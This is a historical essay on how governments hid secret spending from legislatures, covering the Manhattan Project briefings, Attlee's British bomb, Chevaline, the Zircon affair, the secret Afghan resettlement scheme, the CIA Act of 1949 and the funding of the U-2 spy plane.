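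According to the official history, the five returned convinced that the money had been well spent and ready to support the next year's request. Groves wrote that they were so impressed that they asked whether the site needed more. Edmondson warns that some of what Groves said should be treated skeptically, and she could find no record of what Engel himself thought. The visit was still a concession, because members could see that the plants and the town existed and that people were working there, which countered the wilder rumors. But in two days with the managers as guides, they could not learn whether the plants were the right ones or whether cheaper ones would have done.

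### What the members could have done

The seven leaders had the clearest opportunity to refuse the money. If Rayburn and Barkley had declined to handle the request, Roosevelt would have had to find the funds elsewhere or explain himself to more people. But Roosevelt had approved full-scale plants in December 1942, fourteen months before the House briefing, so in 1944 the leaders were deciding whether to stop a wartime project already under way. The deficiencies subcommittee was in a worse position a year later, because refusing the transfer would have meant risking the loss of $1.2 billion of work without knowing what the work was.

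In June 1953 Taber, by then chairman of the House Appropriations Committee, complained to the CIA about its growth and asked its officials to leave their figures with him. According to a CIA record of the meeting, he said that otherwise he would have to omit the agency's money from the appropriation. Congress also had the power to withhold money in 1945, but a peacetime chairman who knew an agency's purpose could use that power, or threaten to, more freely because he had less to fear from being wrong.

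The leaders could also have asked that the project show certain results before it got more money. For instance, they might have asked how much enriched uranium Oak Ridge should have produced by a given date and arranged to hear whether it had. Such a condition could not have gone into a published bill, but they could have agreed on it privately with Stimson. No account of the briefings mentions an agreement like this, or setbacks such as the failure of the first large magnets at Oak Ridge, which engineers traced to rust and dirt in the cooling system. The surviving accounts are short and come mostly from the officials, so the leaders may have asked about such things without it being recorded. If they did not ask, they knew the project's purpose but not how well the work was going.

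The members would have found it hardest to consult experts. Thomas wrote that he had never heard of fission before the meeting, and Rayburn had never heard of Bush. They could not ask their staffs, and a physicist from outside the project would have needed clearance from the people whose work he would judge. The only scientific adviser in the room was Bush, who had helped start the project and was there to ask for money.

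Senior officials in the executive branch also struggled to understand the science. On the flight to Oak Ridge, Groves tried to explain the atom to Stimson with one-page drawings, and Stimson replied that he could not understand a word of it. Sullivan argues that Roosevelt did not understand the science either, and that he relied on best guesses and trust in his subordinates to make decisions. But Roosevelt could call for written reports, and Groves sometimes waited while Roosevelt read one in order to answer his questions. Nothing suggests that the congressional leaders got anything similar.

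### Consent or notice

Pry argues that this was genuine consent. The leaders of both parties learned what the weapon was and what it would cost, and they agreed to fund it. Their colleagues had chosen them and were used to following them, especially in wartime. The executive branch was hardly more open with its own officials, since even the vice president did not know about the bomb. In this view, the seven took responsibility on behalf of Congress, and the project could not have gone ahead without them.

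Bush defended the arrangement in a 1949 book that Pry quotes. He thought a politician's essential talent was knowing whom to trust, and that this allowed a former small-town lawyer on a committee to judge a military program. Congress put billions into the bomb because members trusted their leaders and the leaders trusted Stimson. This defense has some merit, since nobody can check everything and Stimson had earned his reputation. But Bush was one of the people asking to be trusted. Members relying on trust would also have voted the same way if the project had been failing, unless somebody was in a position to notice.

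In the meetings, officials were very deferential to Congress as an equal branch of government. From her reading of the records, Edmondson says they privately regarded telling Congress as a chore that came with needing the money. The timing supports her, because the briefings came when the existing money was no longer enough.

Both views are partly right. The briefings were more than a formality for the seven leaders, who knew the project's purpose and expected cost and could have refused. But they consented, and in return for being told, they promised to stop other members from asking questions, including the appropriators whose job was to ask them. Truman and Engel, who pressed for ordinary scrutiny, were not in the group that knew the purpose, but they mostly wanted to examine housing, land and waste, which they were well able to judge.

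Even Thomas, one of the seven and the former chairman of the Senate subcommittee responsible for the money, saw that the arrangement would be hard to explain. In *The Legislative History of the Atomic Bomb Development* (Thomas, 1944), a letter to Groves, he asked for a statement to include in a history he was compiling for the congressional library. He expected people to ask how the government could have spent so much without the knowledge of Congress, and he wanted help answering them. The archive dates the letter June 10, 1944, but he must have written it later, probably after the war, because he looks back on Stimson's briefing and describes plans for a public record.

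## How the Attlee government built a British bomb without telling Parliament

Britain's wartime leaders shared the atomic secret with even fewer politicians than Roosevelt did. Sir John Anderson was the minister in charge of Britain's share of the work. In March 1944, a month after Stimson briefed the three House leaders, he suggested telling the army, navy and air force ministers. Prime Minister Winston Churchill replied, "I do not agree." The historian Peter Hennessy, who describes the exchange in the British Academy's *The Nuclear Certificate*, adds that no Cabinet or Cabinet committee took part in nuclear decisions until Churchill lost office in July 1945.

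Clement Attlee, who succeeded Churchill, had served in the wartime coalition without knowing that the bomb was nearly ready. His Labour government built a British bomb in peacetime, when it could no longer cite the urgency of war, and hid the decision from Parliament and most of the Cabinet.

### GEN 75 and GEN 163

In August 1945 Attlee set up a small committee of ministers on atomic energy, which the Cabinet Office labeled GEN 75. He told its members that the answer to an atomic bomb on London was an atomic bomb on another great city. That December, according to the British Academy's *Chronology*, the committee approved a reactor at Windscale, in northern England, to produce plutonium. Ministers were paying for bomb material more than a year before any of them formally decided to make a bomb.

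In August 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which barred Americans from sharing nuclear information even with close allies, so Britain would have to pay for everything itself. On October 25 GEN 75 discussed a second plant, to enrich uranium, at a cost of £30 million to £40 million over five years. Hugh Dalton, the chancellor of the exchequer, and Stafford Cripps, the president of the Board of Trade, argued that the economy could not afford it. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, insisted, "We've got to have the bloody Union Jack on top of it", and he prevailed. The remark is not in the official minutes. It is known because Michael Perrin, an adviser who was in the room, repeated it on television in 1982.

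Attlee took the decision on the weapon itself to a different committee, GEN 163, which met only once, on January 8, 1947. He and five other ministers authorized research and development on atomic weapons under special secrecy. Dalton and Cripps were not among them. *What's the Context?* (2022), by British government historians, says the spending ministers' absence was "no coincidence", because the country's finances were desperate and it could not afford the commitment.

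Attlee later gave another reason for keeping the circle small. He told an interviewer that some Cabinet members "were not fit to be trusted with secrets of this kind" (quoted from Hennessy's collection of documents in Lewis (2008), *Book Review*). That may explain why he avoided the full Cabinet, which did not discuss nuclear weapons in detail until 1954, but not why Dalton and Cripps were absent, since they had sat in GEN 75 and already knew most of the secret. They had objected to the cost, and a chancellor's objection to cost is usually the most serious obstacle a project faces before the estimates reach the Commons.

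### Where the cost went

The atomic program belonged to the Ministry of Supply, which bought weapons and equipment for the armed forces. *Dissenting Visions* (Roitto, 2015) explains that the government put the program's money under general subheadings of the ministry's estimates. The ministry already spent heavily on research into aircraft and guided missiles, so a large research figure would not have looked strange.

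The Commons voted the money under a heading that mentioned atomic energy but not a bomb. One grant for 1951–52, printed in Hansard (1952), the official record of Parliament, covered "munitions, aircraft, common-user and other articles and atomic energy". The same sentence also listed research, storage, the administration of the steel industry, the state ordnance factories and the official car service. A British member reading it had a better clue than an American member reading "Expediting Production", but the heading gave no separate amount for atomic energy.

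Churchill returned to office in October 1951. Officials briefed him on Labour's atomic work on November 21, and on December 12 they explained how Labour had concealed its cost from Parliament. The British Academy's *List of Documents and Illustrations* identifies the papers, which include exchanges about the financing with Sir Edward Bridges, who as Cabinet secretary had coordinated the 1947 decision, and with Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser. Hennessy describes Churchill as amazed that Labour had hidden a £100 million budget so successfully. Two days after the second briefing, Churchill authorized a bomb test in Australia.

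The £100 million probably covers the whole atomic program, because ministers always maintained that they could not separate its civil and military parts. Their claim had some basis, since the same research served both purposes, but it also suited a government that did not want to say what a bomb cost.

### What ministers told the Commons

Attlee was fairly open at first. Asked about costs in November 1945, he told the Commons that the research station at Harwell would cost about £1 million to set up and £500,000 a year to run. He also warned of "substantial expenditure" on other developments, which he could not estimate (Hansard, 1945).

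The government's answers to Parliament became much less informative after GEN 163 met. In May 1947 a member asked how atomic research was progressing, how many people worked on it and what it had cost. A junior minister replied with a single sentence, refusing to answer all three questions as contrary to the public interest (Hansard, 1947). By November the government was also refusing to give the total estimated cost of Harwell (Hansard, 1947), although Attlee had offered figures for it two years earlier. In the meantime, ministers had decided to build a weapon. Harwell itself was no more secret than before, but a figure for one site might now have helped somebody estimate the rest.

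John Wilmot, the minister of supply, gave perhaps the most misleading answer of the period. In June 1947 he promised that Parliament would be "kept fully informed" of progress in atomic energy, subject to the public interest (Hansard, 1947). That qualification nullified the promise. The next day he declined to divide the work between civil and military uses, on the grounds that nearly all of it had "both civil and military significance" (Hansard, 1947). An alert member could have inferred from this that the program was partly military.

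The Commons Select Committee on Estimates, which examined spending requests, was able to review part of the program. In the summer of 1947 it reported on government research and found progress at Harwell so poor that it called for an independent inquiry, according to The Spectator's *Research into Research* (1947). The following April Raymond Blackburn, a Labour member who asked about atomic energy more persistently than almost anyone, pressed the new minister of supply, George Strauss, to accept the committee's suggestion that an impartial committee of the House assist him. Strauss replied that he did not think it would be helpful (Hansard, 1948). Such a committee might have examined costs and delays in private, much as a few American appropriators had toured Oak Ridge.

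The government finally disclosed the bomb on May 12, 1948. George Jeger, a Labour member, asked whether the development of modern weapons was making adequate progress. A. V. Alexander, the minister of defense, said it was, and "all types of modern weapons, including atomic weapons, are being developed". Jeger asked for more information about the atomic weapons. Alexander answered that giving it would not be in the public interest, and the exchange ended there (Hansard, 1948).

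Parliament learned the program's purpose sixteen months after GEN 163, from two words in the middle of a sentence. A New Zealand newspaper, the Chronicle (Levin), printed the news the next day in a 59-word report, *High Priority For Atomic Weapons In Britain* (1948).

Ministers then used the disclosure as a reason to say nothing more. In July 1949 Emrys Hughes, a Labour pacifist, asked how much more the government meant to spend on the bomb. Alexander said he had nothing to add to his answer of May 1948 and would send Hughes a copy, according to Hansard (1949), though that answer had not mentioned money.

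In December Hughes tried again, asking Strauss whether Britain could now make an atomic bomb. Strauss would not say. Other members asked how the silence served the public, and Sydney Silverman pointed out that the world already knew the United States and the Soviet Union could make one. Strauss's only explanation was that governments always withhold information about the development of defense projects, "I should have thought for obvious reasons" (Hansard, 1949). Seven weeks later the police charged Klaus Fuchs, who had spied at Los Alamos and since returned to Britain.

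Ministers may also have had a diplomatic motive. Attlee still hoped to revive cooperation with the Americans, who had objected that a nuclear plant in Britain would be insecure, and talking freely about the bomb was unlikely to reassure them. This was a stronger reason for guarding designs and sites than for withholding the total spending from Parliament, which was funding the project.

### The £100 million

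Britain tested its bomb off the Australian coast on October 3, 1952. On October 14 Churchill said that taxpayers had invested very large sums "without the House of Commons having any information of the purposes in view". Emanuel Shinwell, a former Labour minister, asked whether Churchill would now supply the information, since Churchill seemed to think it had been improper to withhold it. According to Hansard (1952), Churchill replied only that it had been "a striking episode".

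Nine days later Churchill said that, as "an old Parliamentarian", he was "rather astonished" that the government could spend well over £100 million without Parliament being aware of it (Hansard 1952). He then said he would follow Labour's precedent in presenting the accounts. He had known about the arrangement for ten months, and in May one of his junior ministers had refused to tell Hughes what the bomb had cost, pointing out that Labour ministers used to give the same answer (Hansard 1952). Churchill's astonishment may have been real in 1951, but by October 1952 he was also teasing Labour.

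Hughes followed up on October 28. He asked what Churchill would do to ensure more public control and discussion, given that well over £100 million had been spent on atomic research without Parliament's knowledge. Churchill said he was content with the precedent. Sir Herbert Williams, a Conservative, objected that the ministry's estimates for the current year provided "precisely £100 million", and that any member could easily have found this out. Norman Smith, a Labour member, added that both the spending and the way the estimates presented it had been in the public interest. The exchange in Hansard (1952) then moved on to cooperation with the United States without anybody settling who was right.

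Williams, the one member who claimed to have found the money in the estimates, had probably found a different £100 million. He cited the estimates for a single year, 1952–53, while Churchill was talking about money that Labour had spent over several years. A hundred million pounds also seems far too much for one year of atomic work. Early in 1953 the minister of supply, Duncan Sandys, said that the original estimate for that year had contained £128 million for all of the ministry's research and development, according to Hansard (1953). The Spectator (1954) reported that the government's estimates for a separate atomic department, published in March 1954, came to £53 million for the year. These headings do not match exactly, so the comparison is rough.

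He was right on the narrower point that the money came from funds Parliament had approved. Sandys had confirmed in March 1952 that spending on the bomb from August 1945 to October 1951 was all "borne on the Vote of the Ministry of Supply" (Hansard, 1952). The Commons had approved the ministry's funding without knowing how much of it was for the bomb.

### Gowing and Roitto

Historians disagree about how much Parliament cared. The standard account is Margaret Gowing's *Independence and Deterrence*, an official history that the UK Atomic Energy Authority commissioned. Gowing held that Parliament had little say in atomic matters and little interest in them. She wrote that under Labour there was "not a single House of Commons debate devoted to atomic energy", only occasional references in debates on foreign affairs or defense. She noted one debate in the Lords, mostly about organization.

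Matti Roitto, a Finnish historian, thinks later writers repeated this without checking. He searched the digitized Hansard from August 1945 to October 1946 for words beginning with "atom" and found that members had raised the subject 150 times, 117 in the Commons and 33 in the Lords. He had found only a handful of these through the printed indexes. Many of the others were under headings such as "Foreign Affairs", and one was under a bill on inshore fishing.

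Some of the 150 are passing mentions, so the total overstates how much sustained attention Parliament gave the subject. But 52 were questions and 19 were adjournment debates, which let members raise a matter without proposing a law. Gowing's sentence is also hard to defend as written. According to Roitto's references, the Commons debate on the Atomic Energy Bill on October 8, 1946 fills more than fifty columns of Hansard. Hansard's *Atomic energy international control* records a debate on international control two days after Alexander's disclosure in 1948, in which one member warned that nations were developing weapons of mass destruction as fast as they could.

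Roitto argues more broadly that this activity constrained the government. His best example is from October 1945, when Blackburn asked Attlee to confirm that Churchill and Roosevelt had made a secret agreement on atomic cooperation. Attlee avoided the question, and his colleague Herbert Morrison had to reply to the debate without revealing much. American newspapers reported the affair, the US government faced awkward questions as a result, and American officials blamed the British. Roitto argues that because many members wanted the United Nations to control atomic energy, ministers had to promote international control in public while they bargained with Washington in secret.

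This is fairly convincing about diplomacy, but it does not cover the bomb. Roitto's count stops three months before GEN 163 met, so it cannot show that members influenced the decision to build the weapon or how much was spent on it. By his own account, the government began with an open policy and became more secretive in response to pressure. He also found that party leaders privately agreed with each other and with the Speaker to limit questions about uranium supplies and the American bomb tests at Bikini. Ministers arranged with Churchill beforehand for the Atomic Energy Bill to pass smoothly, much as Rayburn had done for Stimson in 1944. On the evidence so far, Gowing was wrong that members were uninterested, but closer to the truth about how little power they had.

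### Whether Parliament was deceived

Most members seem not to have pressed very hard on whether Britain was making a bomb. In November 1945 Churchill told the Commons that he took it as "already agreed" that Britain should make atomic bombs, and nobody challenged him. After May 1948 members had official confirmation. Those who wanted an explanation could have moved to cut the Ministry of Supply's estimate and debated the bomb on that motion. But only a few members kept asking questions, and most of them were Labour critics of the government. The Conservative leadership wanted the bomb and had no reason to help them.

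Cost was different, because members asked about it repeatedly and ministers refused to answer. A member who was told that disclosing a figure was "not in the public interest" knew that the government was withholding something, whereas the American legislators who voted for falsely inflated agency budgets did not. "Deceived" therefore seems too strong a word for most of what ministers told the Commons, though Wilmot's promise to keep Parliament fully informed comes closest to deception. But members could not choose to overlook the cost when ministers would not tell them what it was. Many who favored a British bomb might still have asked, as Dalton and Cripps had, whether the country could afford it.

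Churchill was somewhat more open about the hydrogen bomb. His full Cabinet approved it in July 1954, after some ministers had complained of being left out, and the government announced it in a defense paper the following February. But he and his successors continued Labour's practice of concealing the spending, as later governments did with Chevaline, a secret upgrade to Britain's nuclear missiles. Sandys told the Commons that successive governments had refrained from publishing what they spent on particular kinds of military research (Hansard, 1953). In 1956 Hughes asked how much the government had spent on nuclear weapons since 1951, and the minister refused to say. Hughes then reminded him of Churchill's "ferocious attack" on Labour for spending £100 million without telling the House (Hansard, 1956).

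## Chevaline, Zircon and the British rules on secret spending since

From 1969 Britain's main nuclear force consisted of submarines carrying American-made Polaris missiles. The Soviet Union was building defenses around Moscow that might shoot those missiles down, and Chevaline was the British program to get past those defenses. It rebuilt the front end of the missile so that the payload could maneuver in space, and added "penetration aids", devices such as decoys that make the real warheads harder to find and hit.

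Governments of both parties paid for Chevaline much as Attlee had paid for the bomb, with money that Parliament had voted under a general heading. Members did not learn its name or its cost until development was nearly finished.

### Who approved it and what they expected to pay

Some in the government opposed improving Polaris from the start. According to the British Academy, the Ministry of Defence and the Foreign Office supported the idea in December 1967, while the Treasury thought Britain could not afford nuclear weapons and should give them up altogether. Harold Wilson's Labour ministers ordered more studies. In 1968 Lord Rothschild, dissenting from an official inquiry into the Aldermaston weapons laboratory, warned that improving Polaris would bring "additional open-ended expenditure" for no clear advantage.

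Edward Heath's Conservative government inherited the studies. In September 1973, with the research money due to run out at the end of the month, Heath met his foreign secretary, defense secretary and chancellor and found more money. The same four men approved full development on October 30. Unlike in 1947, the chancellor took part in the decision.

Wilson returned to office in March 1974 and, after talking to two colleagues, soon approved a nuclear test in Nevada for the program. The test took place in May, but the Cabinet did not see his paper about it until September. In October Labour won an election on a manifesto that renounced "a new generation of strategic nuclear weapons". The following month Wilson told the full Cabinet that the planned improvements were "relatively cheap" and were not a new generation of missiles. Some ministers disagreed, but the Cabinet accepted the plan.

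| Date | Cost | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| July 1974 | About £170 million over ten years | Ministers on the Cabinet's defense committee |
| November 1974 | "Relatively cheap" | The full Cabinet |
| 1977 | £810 million | James Callaghan, Wilson's successor, and a small group of ministers |
| January 1980 | About £1,000 million | The House of Commons |

Inflation explains only part of this growth. The government had already spent £50 million by June 1974, and adding that to the £170 million estimate gives £220 million. The 1977 estimate was £494 million at 1972 prices. If the two estimates covered the same work, the cost more than doubled in real terms in about three years.

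The £1,000 million figure probably understates the cost in 1980 money. A minister said in Hansard that the estimate combined money already spent with future costs at September 1980 prices, so it seems not to have adjusted past spending for inflation. He put the updated total at £1,030 million, which Hansard misprinted as "£1.030 million".

Callaghan's group decided in 1977 to continue the program despite the new estimate. In December 1976, spending cuts tied to a loan from the International Monetary Fund had briefly put the program in doubt, and a public argument about its price would have been awkward for the government.

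### Pym's announcement

The Conservatives returned to power in May 1979, and in June their defense secretary, Francis Pym, mentioned a "programme to modernise the present Polaris force" in an answer recorded in Hansard (1979). Members who heard him had a hint of the program's existence and purpose.

On January 24, 1980, Pym opened what he said was the first Commons debate on nuclear defense in 15 years. He gave the code name Chevaline, described the work in outline and put the total cost at about £1,000 million. By comparison, running the whole Polaris force cost £165 million that year, according to figures Pym gave in Hansard in October. Hansard (1980) also records that in the January debate he credited the previous Conservative government with pressing ahead with the work and Labour with continuing it. This was accurate, and it made it difficult for either front bench to attack the other.

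He would not say how much the government had spent each year. A week after the debate he told Michael Meacher, a Labour member, that any breakdown would indicate the project's timetable. Hansard also records him saying that spending was past its peak. In May Lord Gardiner asked for the annual figures and the heading they had come under. The minister again refused to give the figures but named the heading, which Hansard records as "Vote 2 of the Supply Estimates Class I". Parliament had approved the money every year without being able to see what it was for.

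There was a case for keeping the purpose secret for a while. A government working party had concluded in 1974 that without the upgrade Britain could no longer be certain its missiles would get through to Moscow. Announcing the program would have revealed British ministers' doubt to the Soviet government. The case for hiding the total cost is weaker. In the same speech, Pym gave a range of £4,000 million to £5,000 million for replacing Polaris before the government had chosen a system, so he evidently did not think a round figure was dangerous in itself. Ministers could also have given the total to a few members in private, as Stimson had done in Washington in 1944.

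### The 1982 agreement

The Public Accounts Committee examined Chevaline in its Ninth Report of the 1981–82 session. The ministry supplied its cost estimate of about £1,000 million for the report.

Secrecy limited the number of people who could react to the overrun, though it did not necessarily cause it, since projects that Parliament knows about also run late and over budget. The estimate rose nearly fivefold between 1974 and 1977, and no committee of MPs had the chance to ask why or to recommend stopping. The Commons was also slow to respond afterwards. In March 1984 it considered a motion to take note of the Ninth Report along with 45 other reports from the same committee (Hansard, 1984).

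The committee and the ministry agreed in 1982 that the ministry would tell the committee about secret projects costing more than £250 million. Chevaline would have passed that mark years before Pym's speech. The ministry did this in an annual confidential statement on defense projects, so committee members could learn of a project without the public or the rest of the House finding out.

But a memorandum appended to the Ninth Report described cases in which the national interest might require the ministry to withhold information from Parliament, and even from the committee itself.

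### Zircon

The exceptions became important in early 1987, during the controversy over Zircon, a secret British spy satellite.

On February 6 Ann Clwyd, a Labour member, asked George Younger, the defense secretary, whether any kind of project was so sensitive that the ministry would not tell even the committee's chairman about it. She also asked when the ministry had last told the chairman about early spending of more than £10 million on a project too secret for the full committee.

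Younger's reply, in Hansard (1987), named no project and gave no date. He cited the 1982 memorandum and said that the ministry could leave large projects out of the confidential statement in the interests of national security. His "understanding" was that in those cases the Comptroller and Auditor General "would expect to consult" the committee's chairman if the circumstances would normally justify a report to Parliament.

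This makes it hard to say whether keeping a satellite like Zircon from the committee would have broken the agreement. If the ministry could exclude a project on security grounds, doing so was within the rules as Younger described them, and the threshold applied only to secret projects it was willing to report. The agreement would have caught a project like Chevaline in its later years, when the main embarrassment was the cost, but it was much less useful for a program whose existence the government wanted to hide.

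The fallback was also weak because the Comptroller and Auditor General could consult the chairman only about projects he knew of. Younger was describing what he thought the Comptroller would do, and he mentioned no duty on the ministry to tell the Comptroller anything.

### The gaps identified in 2024

These arrangements remained in place for decades. The Public Accounts Committee's *Scrutiny of sound financial practice across Government* (2024) listed several other private understandings, including one for briefing two committee chairs on emergency support for banks. The committee called its procedures "poorly codified". The only source it cited for the 1982 agreement was a Commons debate of January 27, 1987, held during the Zircon affair.

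It was especially worried about briefings given to one or two people. A chair who hears a secret alone cannot ask colleagues or staff what they think of it, write a report, or follow the matter up as a committee can. The arrangement depends on what that person happens to know. In some cases there would be no record that the briefing took place.

The committee found two main areas of defense spending that no committee examined properly. One was the "nuclear enterprise", the work of running and renewing Britain's nuclear forces. The responsible part of the ministry expected to spend £99.5 billion on it over ten years, 62% more than it had forecast a year earlier. The other was the special forces. The ministry planned to spend more than £1.1 billion on supporting them but had refused the Defence Committee's requests for more information. The equivalent American command publishes information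 about itself and gives evidence to Congress.

Both areas fell outside the remit of the Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies. The Public Accounts Committee recommended a new select committee for sensitive spending, with members appointed by the House and help from the National Audit Office. It wanted the committee in place before the next election.

The report also argued that secret projects often suffer the same delays and difficulties as openly reported ones. This is plausible, and Chevaline is an example, but it supports the committee's case less than it may seem. If openly reported projects go wrong just as often, reporting does not prevent failure, but it is valuable because members can find out about the failure and decide whether to keep funding the project.

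### The secret Afghan resettlement scheme

On March 25, 2024, the committee agreed the text of that report. On the same day, a Cabinet committee approved a large expansion of a scheme that the Public Accounts Committee knew nothing about. The scheme is the best recent test of whether British rules would bring a large secret expense to Parliament's attention, although it was not a technology program.

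According to the National Audit Office's *The Afghanistan Response Route* (2025), a defense official emailed a spreadsheet to a trusted contact outside the ministry in February 2022 without realizing how much it contained. It held details of about 18,700 Afghans who had applied to move to Britain, mostly because of their work with British forces. The ministry discovered the leak in August 2023, when some details appeared on Facebook, and went to the High Court to stop the news from spreading. On September 1 the court granted a super-injunction, which banned anyone from reporting either the leak or the injunction. This was stricter than what the ministry had originally requested.

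Ministers then created a secret route to Britain for people whom the leak had put at high risk but who did not qualify under the existing scheme. The March decision covered about 2,300 people and 11,500 of their relatives. The government sent the first invitations in April 2024, the same month the Public Accounts Committee published its warning. The ministry later estimated the cost at around £850 million, excluding legal costs and compensation.

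In November 2023 the High Court noted that the injunction did not limit what could be said in Parliament. Ministers chose to stay silent because they believed publicity would make the Taliban more likely to obtain the list, and the ministry left the data loss out of its annual report for 2023–24. The danger they described was to people's lives, which is a stronger reason for secrecy than most governments can offer for hiding a budget figure, but it would still have allowed a confidential briefing.

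According to the Public Accounts Committee's *Afghan data breach*, the ministry told one audit director at the National Audit Office that there was a secret matter involving a data breach. It did not say how many people were affected or what the matter might cost, and it forbade the director to tell anyone else in the office. The ministry did not inform the committee or the Comptroller and Auditor General. The safeguard that Younger described in 1987 could not work, because the official who was supposed to consult the chair did not know there was anything to consult about.

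The secrecy ended on July 15, 2025, after an independent reviewer found that the leak had probably added less to the danger than ministers had feared, and that being on the list was unlikely to be enough to make someone a target. Somebody outside the ministry might have asked sooner how much danger the leak had added, though the reviewer had nearly two years' hindsight.

The disclosure also affected the ministry's accounts. In the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), the ministry's finance director said it had not previously set aside sums in its accounts for the future cost of resettlement schemes. It began to do so after disclosing the breach. These sums, together with a reassessment of legal claims, took the ministry £2.56 billion over the limit Parliament had authorized, although the excess was expected future costs rather than cash already spent.

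### The committee that does not yet exist

Governments normally reply to the Public Accounts Committee within about six weeks. In March 2026 its chair, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, complained that the 2024 recommendation had gone two years without a response and that nobody had really scrutinized nuclear spending in the meantime.

He asked some nuclear questions himself at the hearing. Jeremy Pocklington, the ministry's top civil servant, told him that the nuclear enterprise had cost £10.9 billion in 2024–25, or 18% of the defense budget. Pocklington would not give a ten-year forecast because it would be in a forthcoming plan, which was already late. He also did not have a figure for how much the ministry had used of the £10 billion contingency fund for the new Dreadnought submarines. Parliament now knows that the program exists, what it is for and roughly what it costs each year, but it has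 much more trouble finding out how well the work is going.

The government finally announced in June 2026 that it would seek to set up a new committee to examine nuclear spending and programs, subject to the House's approval (UK Government, *Parliamentary scrutiny of the Defence Nuclear Enterprise*, 2026). The next day, a letter from two ministers proposed that the prime minister appoint the members and that they meet only in private (UK Government, 2026). They would send their findings only to the prime minister and the defense secretary. They would publish only an annual summary of their work, with wording agreed with the government.

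In a second letter, Jarvis and Campbell (2026) said the committee was not expected to have the power to share information with other committees. It could appoint specialist advisers, possibly from the House of Lords.

This would be better than briefing one chair, because several members could compare notes, take evidence and return to a problem year after year. The National Audit Office would also have a committee to receive its classified reports. But the Public Accounts Committee had asked for members appointed by the House and accountable to it. Under the government's plan, a committee that discovered another Chevaline would report it to the ministers responsible and could not tell the members who vote the money. The plan also leaves out the special forces, so that gap would remain.

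The UK Defence Journal's *MPs press for scrutiny of rising nuclear spending* reported that in June the Public Accounts Committee urged the government not to let "political uncertainty" delay the new arrangements. By September the plan was under its third defense secretary in four months, Wes Streeting, and the department was still "working with Parliament to establish" the committee. *New UK Commons committee to scrutinise nuclear spending* (Allison, 2026) reports that the nuclear enterprise spent £12 billion in 2025–26. Over the four years from 2026–27 it is due to receive at least £20 billion more than in the previous four. The money comes from a protected budget, which its managers can spend with fewer outside approvals than before.

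## Spy planes, satellites and the hidden intelligence budget

Britain has mostly handled secret spending through private understandings between ministers and committee chairs, while the United States wrote much of its practice into law. During the war, officials had needed help from a few congressional leaders to get new money for the bomb. But in 1949 Congress gave the CIA, then two years old, standing permission to receive money through other departments' budgets and to spend some of it without producing receipts.

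### The Central Intelligence Agency Act of 1949

Section 6 of the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 110* allowed the CIA to receive money from any other government agency "without regard to any provisions of law limiting or prohibiting transfers between appropriations". Congress could vote money to the Air Force, for example, and the Air Force could pass part of it to the CIA. The transfer needed approval only from the Bureau of the Budget, which worked for the President. The CIA could then ignore any limits Congress had attached to the original appropriation, which exempted it from the rule that officials may spend money only on the purpose Congress chose.

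Under Section 10, when the CIA spends money for "confidential, extraordinary, or emergency" purposes, the director can sign a certificate for the amount, which serves as the voucher. An outside auditor then has nothing to check the certified amount against. Section 7 also exempts the agency from laws that would require it to publish its functions, salaries or number of employees.

Unlike the 1793 law on foreign negotiations, the 1949 act let the government hide the size of the CIA's budget as well as the details of its spending. The House passed the bill by 348 votes to 4 without a full explanation of it. The House committee wrote in its report that much of the information was too confidential to include.

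In CIA's *Confidential Funds*, a study from the early 1950s, the agency's own lawyers wrote that a literal reading of the act gave the director "absolute power" over this money. They warned that the agency had to guard constantly against abuse, because if outsiders learned of any, Congress would probably investigate and might rewrite the law. This risk did restrain the agency, but only weakly, because it depended on outsiders finding out.

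Both provisions are still in force. The transfer clause is now in *50 U.S.C. § 3506*, with the Office of Management and Budget in place of the old bureau. The certificate clause remains in the U.S. Code (2018) almost word for word.

### How the CIA paid for the U-2

The U-2 was a spy plane built to fly at about 70,000 feet, above the reach of Soviet fighters. President Eisenhower wanted civilians to run the program because losing a military aircraft deep inside the Soviet Union could start a war, according to the CIA's internal history, *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992). On November 19, 1954, Air Force and CIA officials agreed over lunch that the money should pass through the CIA's "unvouchered channels", whether it came from the Air Force or the CIA. Eisenhower approved the project five days later.

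Nobody had decided who would pay. Allen Dulles, the CIA's director, put his assistant Richard Bissell in charge, and Bissell asked him about the money. "That wasn't even mentioned," Dulles replied. "You'll have to work that out." When Bissell raised it again at a Pentagon meeting on December 3, the Air Force officials looked at him in silence.

He and Dulles turned to the CIA's Contingency Reserve Fund, which paid for covert activities. Dulles could draw on it with the approval of the President and the budget director, without asking Congress. In mid-December Eisenhower authorized $35 million, according to a fuller copy of the history that the CIA released in 2017.

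Lockheed asked $26 million for 20 airframes, a two-seat trainer and spare parts. The CIA's general counsel, Lawrence Houston, said he could budget only $22.5 million because he needed the rest of the $35 million for cameras and life-support equipment. They agreed on a fixed price, to be reviewed when the work was three-quarters done. Lockheed had already started, and on February 21, 1955, nine days before the formal contract, Bissell wrote a check for $1,256,000 and mailed it to the home of Kelly Johnson, the company's chief engineer.

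The Air Force supplied the engines from a batch already in production for its bombers and other aircraft, because a separate order might have exposed the project. It also provided 109 of the 357 people in the 1955 staffing plan. The $35 million therefore covered only part of the government's spending, and the rest was in Air Force accounts that did not reveal the spy plane.

Lockheed delivered the planes on time. The final price for the original 20, including a profit of about $1.95 million, was $18,977,597, roughly $3.5 million less than Houston had budgeted. Richelson (2013), in *The Secret History of the U-2 — and Area 51*, calls this "a miracle in today's defense contracting world".

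The U-2 is good evidence that secret procurement can work well. Unvouchered money let the CIA skip competitive bidding, which saved time and limited the number of people who knew about the plane. But Pedlow and Welzenbach also attribute the low price to tooling from an existing Lockheed fighter, and say that only the wings and tail were unique. Chris Pocock, a British historian of the plane, doubts that so little was new. Johnson's engineers also helped keep the price down by working within 50 feet of the assembly line, where they could fix problems in hours, which they could have done on an open program too.

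The price remained blacked out in the official history until 2013, when Richelson obtained a less censored copy. That was 53 years after the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 and put its pilot, Francis Gary Powers, on trial.

### Four members of Congress

Dulles first told members of Congress about the U-2 on February 24, 1956, 15 months after Eisenhower approved it. He met Senators Richard Russell and Leverett Saltonstall, the senior members of the Armed Services Committee and its CIA subcommittee. On their advice he then briefed Clarence Cannon and John Taber, the senior members of the House Appropriations Committee. According to Pedlow and Welzenbach, these four were the only members of Congress who officially knew about the U-2 for the next four years. The House Armed Services Committee received no briefing until after the Soviets shot Powers down.

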